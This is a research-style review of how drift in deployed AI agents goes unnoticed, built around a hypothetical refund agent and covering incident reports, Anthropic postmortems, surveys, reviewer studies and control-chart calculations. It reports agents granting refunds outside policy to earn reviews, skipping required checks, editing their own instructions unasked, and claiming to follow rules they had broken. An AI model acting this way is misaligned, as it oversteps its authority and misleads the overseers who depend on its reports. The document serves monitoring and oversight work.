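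## Reported incidents in which wrong decisions continued unnoticed

Without a month-by-month record of real decisions, the closest evidence that agents drift after deployment comes from accounts of individual cases. The accounts most like the running example are secondhand and give little detail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented its own cases much better, but most of them involve poor answers rather than policy breaches.

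### The refund agent that chased good reviews

Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* mentions a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. It is a short summary of a CNBC article, which it attributes to Barbara Booth, about AI systems that go wrong without anyone noticing. Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* gives the article's publication date as March 1, 2026.

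A newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish attributes the case to IBM's vice-president of software cybersecurity and gives more detail. In its account, a customer received a refund and left a positive review. The agent's goal was customer satisfaction, so it connected the two events and began granting refunds freely, outside the policy, to earn more good reviews.

Two weeks after the CNBC article, Amla (2026), an executive at the technology-services company Kyndryl, told the same story in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* without giving a source. In his version, the customer talked the agent into the first refund. None of these retellings names the company, gives dates or sums of money, or explains how anyone discovered the problem.

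Amla is also inconsistent about what the agent did wrong. He first writes that the refunds "violated company policy", then that the agent "did not violate a rule" but exploited a gap between its rules and the rewards it could observe. He recommends putting policy into code. If the agent broke a written rule, a check in the payment tool's code could have blocked the refunds, but if the policy had a gap, code written from it would have the same gap.

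The retellings also leave out how the agent learned of the review. Public reviews reach a language model only if someone feeds them into its instructions, memory or training. A company could well do this, and in the simulation by Shao and colleagues, published the year before, an agent that stored customers' ratings later behaved in almost exactly the way the IBM account describes. The resemblance makes the mechanism in the IBM account more plausible, but it also makes the account harder to treat as independent evidence. The similarity alone can't show that one came from the other.

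TinyFish adds that review scores and satisfaction rose, the dashboard was green and the monitoring detected no problem. Amla and Virtuwise don't mention a dashboard, so these details may be TinyFish's inference. One would expect them with an agent that gives money away, but its approval rate would have risen too, as in Case B.

### The drinks maker and its holiday labels

The same CNBC article describes a drinks maker whose AI system failed to recognise the company's products in holiday packaging. In TinyFish's retelling, the system misread the data and increased production, while output, throughput and efficiency looked healthy. The company found out when hundreds of thousands of surplus cans began to fill its warehouses. TinyFish doesn't say how long it took to find out.

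The labels had changed but, as far as the retellings show, the system and its rules had not. This makes it a case of virtual drift, a change in the inputs. The company knew about the new labels in advance and could have tested the system on them before the season began.

The drinks maker's mistake was easier to notice than a refund company's, because surplus cans take up space. Market Realist's *Expert warns AI’s biggest issue isn’t the mass layoffs* (2026) quotes another executive from the CNBC article, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, who says that small errors compound over weeks or months and that "because nothing crashes, it can take time before anyone realizes". Her remark is general, and the quotation doesn't include a specific case.

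### The credit agent that skipped its income check

Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month* retells a consultant's account of an agent that supported high-risk lending decisions. It attributes the account to a July 2026 report in the trade magazine CIO. CIO had already published an article on the same theme, *Agentic AI systems don’t fail suddenly*, in February 2026, so the July date may be wrong.

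At launch, the agent reliably verified an applicant's income before making a recommendation, and reviewers had no concerns. The team then adjusted the prompts for efficiency, added a tool for one unusual type of case, upgraded the model and changed how the agent retried failed steps. None of these changes stood out, and no single run produced an obviously wrong result.

The consultant wrote, "Nothing failed and there was no incident." Someone noticed the problem only after comparing many runs. The agent was now skipping the income check in roughly 20 to 30% of cases and reaching conclusions faster with less evidence.

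This is the press account closest to slow drift, and it includes a figure for the change. But the figure measures whether the agent followed procedure, and an agent that skips a check may still reach the right decision. The retelling omits how many recommendations were wrong, how many months passed and which of the four changes mattered. Live in the Future also calls the system a pilot, so its recommendations may not have decided any loans.

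A similar fault in the running example could be expensive. Suppose the refund agent skips a check on a quarter of requests and grants half of the ineligible requests it doesn't check. Wrongful approvals would rise from 30 to about 98 a week, but the approval rate would only rise from 68% to a little over 71%, which a company might blame on a bad batch of goods. The fault would be much clearer in the agent's logs, where the share of cases with a completed check would fall from 100% to 75%.

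The agent in the article's title, Hazel, posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that its personality file had been edited 14 times in 30 days. Its owner had made two of the edits, and Hazel had made the other 12 without being asked. Hazel found the changes by comparing the file with an earlier version at the start of each session.

The only evidence that the edits happened as described is the agent's own account. This is weak evidence, because agents in the handbook experiments often reported that they had followed rules they had just broken. The comparison is still a sensible check for a company to run on its agent's instructions and memory, and it doesn't require anyone to judge any refunds.

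### Six changes that made Claude worse

Anthropic has published dated, first-hand accounts of six changes that made its products worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three 2025 faults in the servers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three 2026 changes to the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
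|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | about 10 to 18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
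| An instruction kept replies short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The first fault at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

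A fault on this initial scale would affect 16 of the refund agent's requests a week and would be very hard to see in its figures. Even if the agent got all 16 wrong, decision quality would fall by less than one percentage point, and only about five of the errors would be wrongful approvals.

Repeating a saved set of questions could miss the third fault, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations the server had run just before. The underlying error was older than the fault, but a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

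Anthropic normally checks a release with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss the mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

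Users' complaints eventually prompted the investigation. The first ones, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began. An earlier fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, mentioned by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, ended much sooner, after 56.5 hours.

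InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users in the 2026 episode also described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the product and which features they used. The first change was deliberate. Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default level of reasoning and announced this inside the product. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower level, but the company misjudged how much the loss would matter. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision after 34 days.

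The second change contained a programming error. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, to save time. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews missed the error, as did several layers of automated tests. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code themselves, but two unrelated internal experiments made the error hard for them to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week.

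In the third change, Anthropic added an instruction that limited final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. A refund company could easily shorten its agent's replies in the same way. It would probably not think of this as a change to refund decisions, so it might not retest them.

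After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. In 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The promise may still have helped, since the company could immediately confirm that the servers and the model were working normally. The new faults were in the layer above them. A refund company that rents a model is responsible for its own version of that layer, which its supplier's tests don't cover.

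Each of the 2026 changes was sudden, but they affected different users at different times. Anthropic writes that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". This gives some support to the earlier conjecture that several sudden, narrow changes can resemble one slow decline.

Anthropic credits users with exposing the problems in both years. A refund company can't count on the same warning about wrongful approvals.

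### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

Anthropic's experiments with an AI shopkeeper are closer to refund work, because customers pressured the agent over decisions about money. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted a month, according to The Decoder. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

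Customers talked the agent into issuing numerous discount codes. It let others use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of an employee discount in a shop whose customers were almost all employees, the agent agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid.

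The mistake was visible, since Anthropic was tracking the shop's net worth and at least one customer had pointed it out. The agent was also open to persuasion from the start, so this looks more like a constant error than drift. The episode does show that an agent's promise to follow a new rule is poor evidence that it will. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, and reports that memory was a substantial problem. Either could explain the relapse. A refund company should therefore check an agent's decisions after a rule change, even if the agent has acknowledged the new rule.

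The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools. It also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away. The shop then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. It refused over a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

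A manager who watched only discounts would have thought the problem nearly solved. This is the best-documented case here of one measure improving while related losses grew. But the figures are counts rather than rates, and the shop opened new locations during this phase, so some of the extra refunds may reflect extra sales. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the refunds were unjustified. It does say that the two agents shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same model, which is a reason to doubt that a second copy of a refund agent's model would supervise it well.

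The shop did become profitable, and Anthropic gives much of the credit to fixed procedures, such as making the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts. But employees were also growing tired of pressing for deals, which may explain part of the improvement. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal found new ways to get free goods when Anthropic handed them the shop. An agent's record can improve because fewer people are testing its weaknesses. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which word spread that asking for an exception worked.

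### What incident reports leave out

Anthropic's reports are strong evidence that a change can harm a live system for weeks and get past the tests of a company with a great deal of expertise. The press accounts add plausible examples from other businesses. No number of such reports can show how common the problem is, because a case has to pass two filters before anyone can read about it:

published cases = all cases × share that someone notices × share of those that someone publishes

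Ten published cases could represent a total of 40 if people notice half of all cases and publish half of those, or 10,000 if they notice one in 50 and publish one in 20 of those.

No collection of incidents can include drift that nobody has noticed. The company in Case A has no incident to report, so from outside it looks the same as a company whose agent works correctly.

The first of Anthropic's 2025 faults misrouted a small share of requests for more than three weeks, and the resulting complaints looked ordinary. Then two more faults appeared, and a traffic change made the first one worse. Without these developments, the misrouting might have continued for much longer, and the public might never have heard of it.

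The filters also skew which errors become public. Errors that annoy customers or fill a warehouse are more likely to come to light than errors that people benefit from, so published cases probably include too few wrongful approvals. The filters also make faults look shorter than they are, because a fault's full duration can be known only after someone finds it. Anthropic's six changes lasted between 4 and 34 days, but figures like these leave out an agent that has been applying an outdated rule for two years without anyone noticing.

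Some biases could instead exaggerate the problem. The IBM executive's refund agent appears in at least three retellings, one of which cites no source, so a reader who counted articles could mistake one case for several. Many people who retell these stories also sell a remedy. TinyFish and Beam AI both cite the 91% figure from Vela and colleagues as support, although it comes from predictive models, not deployed agents.

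Measuring how common drift is would require auditing the decisions of randomly chosen agents, including those whose operators see nothing wrong. Surveys of operators can reach companies that would never publish an incident, but they miss any drift the operators haven't noticed.

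## What operators monitor and what human reviewers notice

Whether a company notices drift depends first on what it measures. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey replies from people who build agents. They concentrated on the 86 replies about systems in live use or a pilot. The survey ran from July to October 2025, mostly through events and a course at Berkeley, a practitioners' meetup and social media, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards their own contacts. The sponsors include Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies that sell AI.

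### How teams check their agents

Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people with deployed agents said how they evaluate them. They could choose several methods, and 74% chose human checks, 52% a model judge and 42% fixed rules. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as agents that "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents who chose human checks may have relied more on another method. With 31 answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

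In "checks by people", the person may be an expert who approves an action before it happens, an operator, or the user who receives the answer. Most of these agents also work under closer supervision than the refund agent, which pays without approval. About two-thirds take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 52% serve the company's own employees. The 74% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often anyone checks agents like the refund agent.

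Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with known correct answers). They relied instead on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions of an agent to different users.

Speed is easier to measure than correctness. Eighty percent of respondents built their agents to raise productivity, and only 12% to reduce risk. The interviewed teams commonly measured productivity by the total time a task takes, which a refund agent can shorten by being lenient. One team learned of its insurance agent's errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

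The study's 13 main findings do not include how many teams compare decisions with the current policy. Pan and colleagues say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could provide that figure.

How teams choose cases for review also affects what reviewers notice. Two of the interviewed teams have a model judge score its confidence in each response. They send low-confidence cases to experts and also check a random sample of the rest. A judge using the old refund rules would likely give a high score to a refund that follows them, so a company that dropped the random checks to save money would lose its best chance of finding an outdated rule.

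Review can take a lot of staff time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 requests a week, that would be 784 reviews for one system and 592 for the other.

The NIST workshops give some idea of why companies find correctness hard to monitor. Rao and colleagues gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies in April and May 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said they lacked reliable correct answers to compare an AI system's outputs with. They also asked how to keep technical and policy documents consistent, and "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" One warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

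Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Relying on the approval rate is an example. But the workshops collected only concerns, so we can't tell from them what share of companies has any of these problems.

### What executives report about incidents

A more recent survey covers many more companies, but its respondents are senior executives, who may know little about an agent's daily work. For IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), the research firm Censuswide questioned executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that the survey ran from September 14 to 24 and sampled 3,221 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

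Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. The definition of an incident was broad and included agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches. Of the organisations with such an incident, 40% said they had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

Only 35% of respondents said their organisation runs agents in production, but 80% reported an incident. At least 45% of all respondents therefore reported an incident at an organisation without agents in production. Many of the incidents must have involved other AI systems or agents still in trials, so the 80% is not a failure rate for agents.

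Self-reports also miss drift that nobody has noticed. The company in Case A, for example, would report an incident only after it began auditing its refunds and found the stale rules. A high reported figure can therefore result from good detection as well as from badly behaved agents.

The 40% is ambiguous too. Nordqvist points out that a company may have retrained staff or changed its software without rewriting its policy, and that escalating a problem doesn't mean solving it. He also notes that IBM has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI technology and consulting.

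IBM also asked executives what they expect to need by 2027 to manage agents that act without approval at each step. Thirty percent chose real-time monitoring and audit trails of agents' decisions, slightly fewer than the 33% who chose contracts that define the vendor's liability for failures.

### Who compares the agent with the policy

Even with a complete audit trail, it may be nobody's job to compare the agent's decisions with the current policy. Suppose the returns manager in the running example shortens the return window from 30 days to 14 and updates the website. The engineers who run the agent see no failed payments and a steady approval rate, and the finance department sees the usual $54,400 a week in refunds. The returns manager may assume the engineers updated the agent, while the engineers may not know the rule changed.

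Some indirect survey evidence fits this picture. In the IBM survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When asked who answers for harmful outcomes from agents, only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, which was the most common choice. IBM interprets this as a lack of consensus on accountability, but it could also mean that each company has a clear owner whose job title differs from company to company. The figure also doesn't show whether the person responsible hears about changes to business rules.

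Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) states that "no one owns the consequences when AI models drift", but it offers no data to support this, and Gartner sells advice on such problems. The paper's main recommendation is still reasonable: a company should make one business executive responsible for drift, with a budget and the authority to act, rather than leave it to engineers.

Gartner also recommends comparing the financial results for identical customer profiles from week to week. This could detect the growing leniency in Case B if the profiles included the kinds of requests the agent had begun to grant. It would show no change in Case A, where the agent gives the same answers every week while the correct answers change.

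Supplier contracts can also leave drift unmonitored. Gartner advises technology companies to state in their contracts that drift is a natural characteristic of AI, not a breach of warranty, and to make customers responsible for monitoring high-risk outcomes. A shop that buys its refund agent under such a contract has agreed to monitor those outcomes itself. If only its lawyers read that clause, the returns team and the engineers may each think the supplier is doing the monitoring.

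### Checks for unplanned changes

*AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that a company store an approved version of an agent's configuration, including its prompts, tool permissions and decision limits. The company should require a written reason and a sign-off for any change in live use. It should also take regular snapshots of the configuration in development, testing and live use, compare them, and investigate any difference that an approved change doesn't explain.

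Scheduled comparisons are good protection against some of the causes described earlier. If an engineer loosened the refund instructions during a busy weekend and forgot to restore them, the next comparison would reveal the change. AWS notes that these comparisons can also find small differences that build up over months.

However, the method checks for unplanned changes by comparing the agent with its own approved configuration, so it can't detect that the agent never received a new rule. In Case A, both the approved and the live instructions contain the old refund rules. Every snapshot matches for six months while wrongful approvals rise from 30 to 372 a week.

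The check can miss other changes too. If the supplier replaces the model behind a general model name, the name in the configuration stays the same. AWS's list of settings doesn't mention agent memory, so an agent that learned leniency from stored cases would also match its approved version unless the company added memory to the snapshots. The instruction that shortened Claude Code's replies was an approved change, so a comparison wouldn't have flagged it.

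A company could fix the main gap by recording which version of the refund policy each approved configuration implements. When the returns team publishes a new version, the two version numbers no longer match, and someone has to update the agent or confirm that the change doesn't affect it. The record would show when an update is due, but not whether the agent follows the new rule afterwards.

### Whether reviewers catch an agent's errors

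People who review an agent's decisions often miss its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised a coding agent. They could edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent before accepting its work. Some of the agent's programs had a silent defect, meaning that they passed all the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 participants. They were confident even when they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

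A refund issued under an outdated rule is much like a silent defect, because the order exists, the amount is right and the payment succeeded. The reviewer has to look up the current rule to see the error. Reviewers who learned the old return window may not check, and will then agree with the agent because they are relying on the same outdated rule.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants in each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised the agent on three tasks at once. Together, the participants and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added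 items, but the agent had added only two to the basket.

In the last study, a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than those who used the old display, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in their wrong answer. A company that judged reviews by speed or by reviewers' confidence would have considered the new display a success.

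Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the second study, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that a refund reviewer needs to see the current rule beside the order date, rather than the agent's account of its reasoning.

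Seeing the agent's decision first can also sway a reviewer's judgement. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with an AI system's suggested rating beside them. In 12 of 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Differences between the cases could explain some of the drop, but its size, and the smaller drop among experienced radiologists, suggest that many radiologists were following the AI.

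*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind that companies often send to people. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference. But the questions were hard, and even people who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reviewer who has the order date and the refund policy should usually do better.

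A company could have its reviewers decide each case before they see what the agent decided. This takes longer than confirming the agent's decision, but it removes the kind of suggestion that swayed the radiologists.

The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If a refund reviewer can confirm a decision with one click but has to fill in a form to overturn it, the review will probably undercount errors.

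Companies that ask a person to approve each action also risk approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests can wear down reviewers' attention until they approve actions by reflex, and how they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. The paper is a risk framework, not an experiment, and does not estimate how quickly attention declines.

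### When errors are rare

At launch, 30 of the refund agent's 1,360 weekly approvals are wrong, so a reviewer of approved refunds would see about one wrong decision in every 45. Experiments on other tasks show that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses two experiments in which 96 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The share of cancerous cells varied from 10% to 90%. The students knew the share before each block but got no feedback during the main part of the experiments. They missed a larger proportion of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer, and missed 51.1% of them when the share was 10%.

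Adding reviewers made this worse. If each of three reviewers independently spots an error with probability p, the chance that a majority spots it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each independently catch an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is greater than p only when p is above one half. At 10% prevalence, p was 0.489, so the formula gives 0.484. When Epping and colleagues combined up to seven students' answers, majority votes likewise reduced misses in most conditions but increased them at 10% prevalence. A company that sends each refund to three reviewers and follows the majority can't assume that this will fix a tendency to overlook wrongful approvals.

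The prevalence effect would do the most harm in the first weeks of drift, when finding the drift would save the most money. By the sixth month of Case A, 27% of approvals are wrong, so reviewers should find errors more easily. Reading a cell image is a difficult visual judgement, but comparing a 20-day-old order with a 14-day limit is simple once the reviewer has both numbers. The effect is therefore probably more relevant to refunds that depend on photographs of damage.

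These experiments don't show whether people notice errors that slowly become more common. The students worked through blocks with fixed, announced shares of cancerous cells, and nobody spent months reviewing an agent whose errors increased by a few each week. A reviewer in that position might come to see the newer errors as normal, or might notice a pattern that a short experiment wouldn't reveal.

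### When review works

Review works better when reviewers know the task and have a reason to care about the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the other four had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. The radiologists show that expertise isn't always enough, but a refund specialist is likely to be a better reviewer than someone paid by the case to review unfamiliar orders.

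Judges often reject automated advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges in one study followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, but others did worse, partly because they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. A high rate of overruled decisions therefore doesn't prove that review is working. A refund company would need to check whether its reviewers' corrections follow the policy.

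Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a live platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. Workers also labelled images with known answers, which gave them feedback. In some conditions 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, and in others 50% were. Some workers answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. Balanced feedback and probability answers both reduced misses. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards, using the images with known answers, improved the results further.

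A refund company could copy this by mixing past cases with known answers into its reviewers' queue, half of them wrongful approvals, and telling reviewers afterwards how they did. After each rule change, it would need to add cases that test the new rule, since the old cases would only test knowledge of the old rules. Reviewers who expect more errors will probably also flag more correct refunds, so someone would have to recheck the flagged cases.

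The planted cases would also show how many errors the reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of the planted wrongful approvals and, after the second check, confirm 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the sample contained about 20 real wrongful approvals.

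## How soon different monitors would notice: calculations on the refund agent

How soon a company discovers drift depends on which decisions it checks and how it reads the results. The running example is simple enough that we can calculate how long each kind of monitor would take to notice. In Case A, the agent misses a monthly tightening of the rules, and in Case B it grows more lenient each week under unchanged rules.

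Real monitors would usually be slower than these calculations suggest, because the calculations assume that the company knows the agent's launch figures exactly, that one customer's request has no effect on another's, and that reviewers judge every case correctly under the current policy.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart is a plot of a measure over time with limits that signal when the measure has moved more than chance explains. The classic version puts the limits three standard deviations above and below the normal level. For a share p calculated from n decisions, the standard deviation is

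σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the weekly approval rate is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 2,000) = 0.0104, or 1.04 percentage points. Limits set three standard errors either side of 68% are therefore about 64.9% and 71.1%.

This chart judges each week on its own, so a small but lasting change can stay inside the limits for months. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small deviations instead. The company first expresses each week's approval rate aₜ as a number of standard deviations from normal:

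zₜ = (aₜ − 0.68) / 0.0104

It then updates a running total, which starts at zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation and is usually set to half the shift the company wants to detect. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a week adds to the total only if its rate is more than half a standard deviation above normal. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls in the rate.

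*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) expresses the same settings in the measure's own units, as K = kσ and H = hσ. For the approval rate, the allowance K is 0.52 points and the threshold H is 5.2 points. The normal level can be a target or an average from an earlier period. If the agent was already drifting during that period, the chart treats the drift as normal.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, compares the two charts. With one point a week, its figures give these average waits before an alarm:

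| Lasting shift | Three-standard-deviation chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

A shift of one standard deviation means about 21 extra approvals a week. If all of them are wrong, the company loses about $37,000 before the ordinary chart signals and about $9,000 before the CUSUM does. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so people often run both, according to the textbook.

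### The approval rate in Cases A and B

In Case B, the approval rate climbs by 0.3 points a week, or 0.29 standard deviations. Suppose that each week's rate is exactly its expected value, with no chance variation. On this average path, the rate is 71.0% in week 10 and 71.3% in week 11, when it crosses the upper limit. The CUSUM crosses its threshold in week 8:

| Week | Approval rate | Standard deviations above normal | CUSUM |
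|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 68.6% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 69.2% | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 69.5% | 1.44 | 2.03 |
| 6 | 69.8% | 1.73 | 3.25 |
| 7 | 70.1% | 2.01 | 4.77 |
| 8 | 70.4% | 2.30 | 6.57 |

By the end of week 8, the extra wrongful approvals have cost $8,640. By the end of week 11, they have cost $15,840.

The average path exaggerates the CUSUM's lead, because an unusually high week can push the rate over the ordinary chart's limit early. Accounting for the chance of an alarm in each week reduces the ordinary chart's average delay from 11 weeks to 8.4. *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, Knoth's manual page for a statistics program, lists the CUSUM's average delays under steady drift. With the same allowance and a slightly higher threshold, the delay is 14.7 periods for a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per period and 5.5 periods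 for a drift of 0.5. Case B's drift lies between these, so the CUSUM's delay should be about seven or eight weeks. The CUSUM would probably alert the company only about one week sooner, because the leniency grows fast enough for the ordinary chart to detect it quickly too.

In Case A, the approval rate stays at 68% for all six months, so any alarm from either chart would be false.

The chart becomes useful if the company moves its centre line to the rate it expects under the new rule, which is 65.3% after the first tightening. An agent that missed the change has a rate about 2.5 standard deviations above that line. A CUSUM then gains about two points a week and crosses its threshold in the third week, without anyone reviewing refunds. But if the company's estimate of how many requests the rule affects is wrong by one percentage point, an agent that follows the rule perfectly will set off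 a false alarm after about 11 weeks on average.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring language models' decisions, includes a related check that compares the mix of decisions in the latest 50 cases with the usual mix. It also tracks the model's confidence in each decision. In Case A, the mix of decisions stays the same, and there is no particular reason for the agent's confidence to be low when it applies an old rule.

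### Seasonal swings

The standard deviation of 1.04 points includes only chance variation in which requests arrive each week. In a real shop, the eligible share also varies with holidays, promotions and faulty batches. Suppose its weekly standard deviation is two points. This alone would give the approval rate a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(1.04² + 1.8²) = 2.08 points. On the average path, the ordinary chart now detects Case B in week 21, and the CUSUM detects it in week 12.

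Longer swings in the eligible share cause false alarms. If gift returns lower the share by three points throughout January, the approval rate falls by 2.7 points, and a CUSUM set to detect falls raises an alarm in the third week even though the agent is working normally.

Continually recalculating the limits from recent weeks can hide a slow drift, because the limits move with it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found this in simulations, and also found that fixed limits flag legitimate change. In Case B, a centre line set at the average of the previous eight weeks would always lag the current rate by 1.35 points, or 1.3 standard deviations, so the average path would never cross the limit.

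Hospitals face a similar problem, since a ward that admits sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is good, but they have a better method for handling it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, which add up departures from the results expected for the patients treated. A refund company could estimate each request's chance of approval from the product, the order's age and the season, then add up the differences between actual and expected approvals. This would remove much of the January swing. The method would still miss Case A if the company estimated those chances from the agent's decisions under the old rules.

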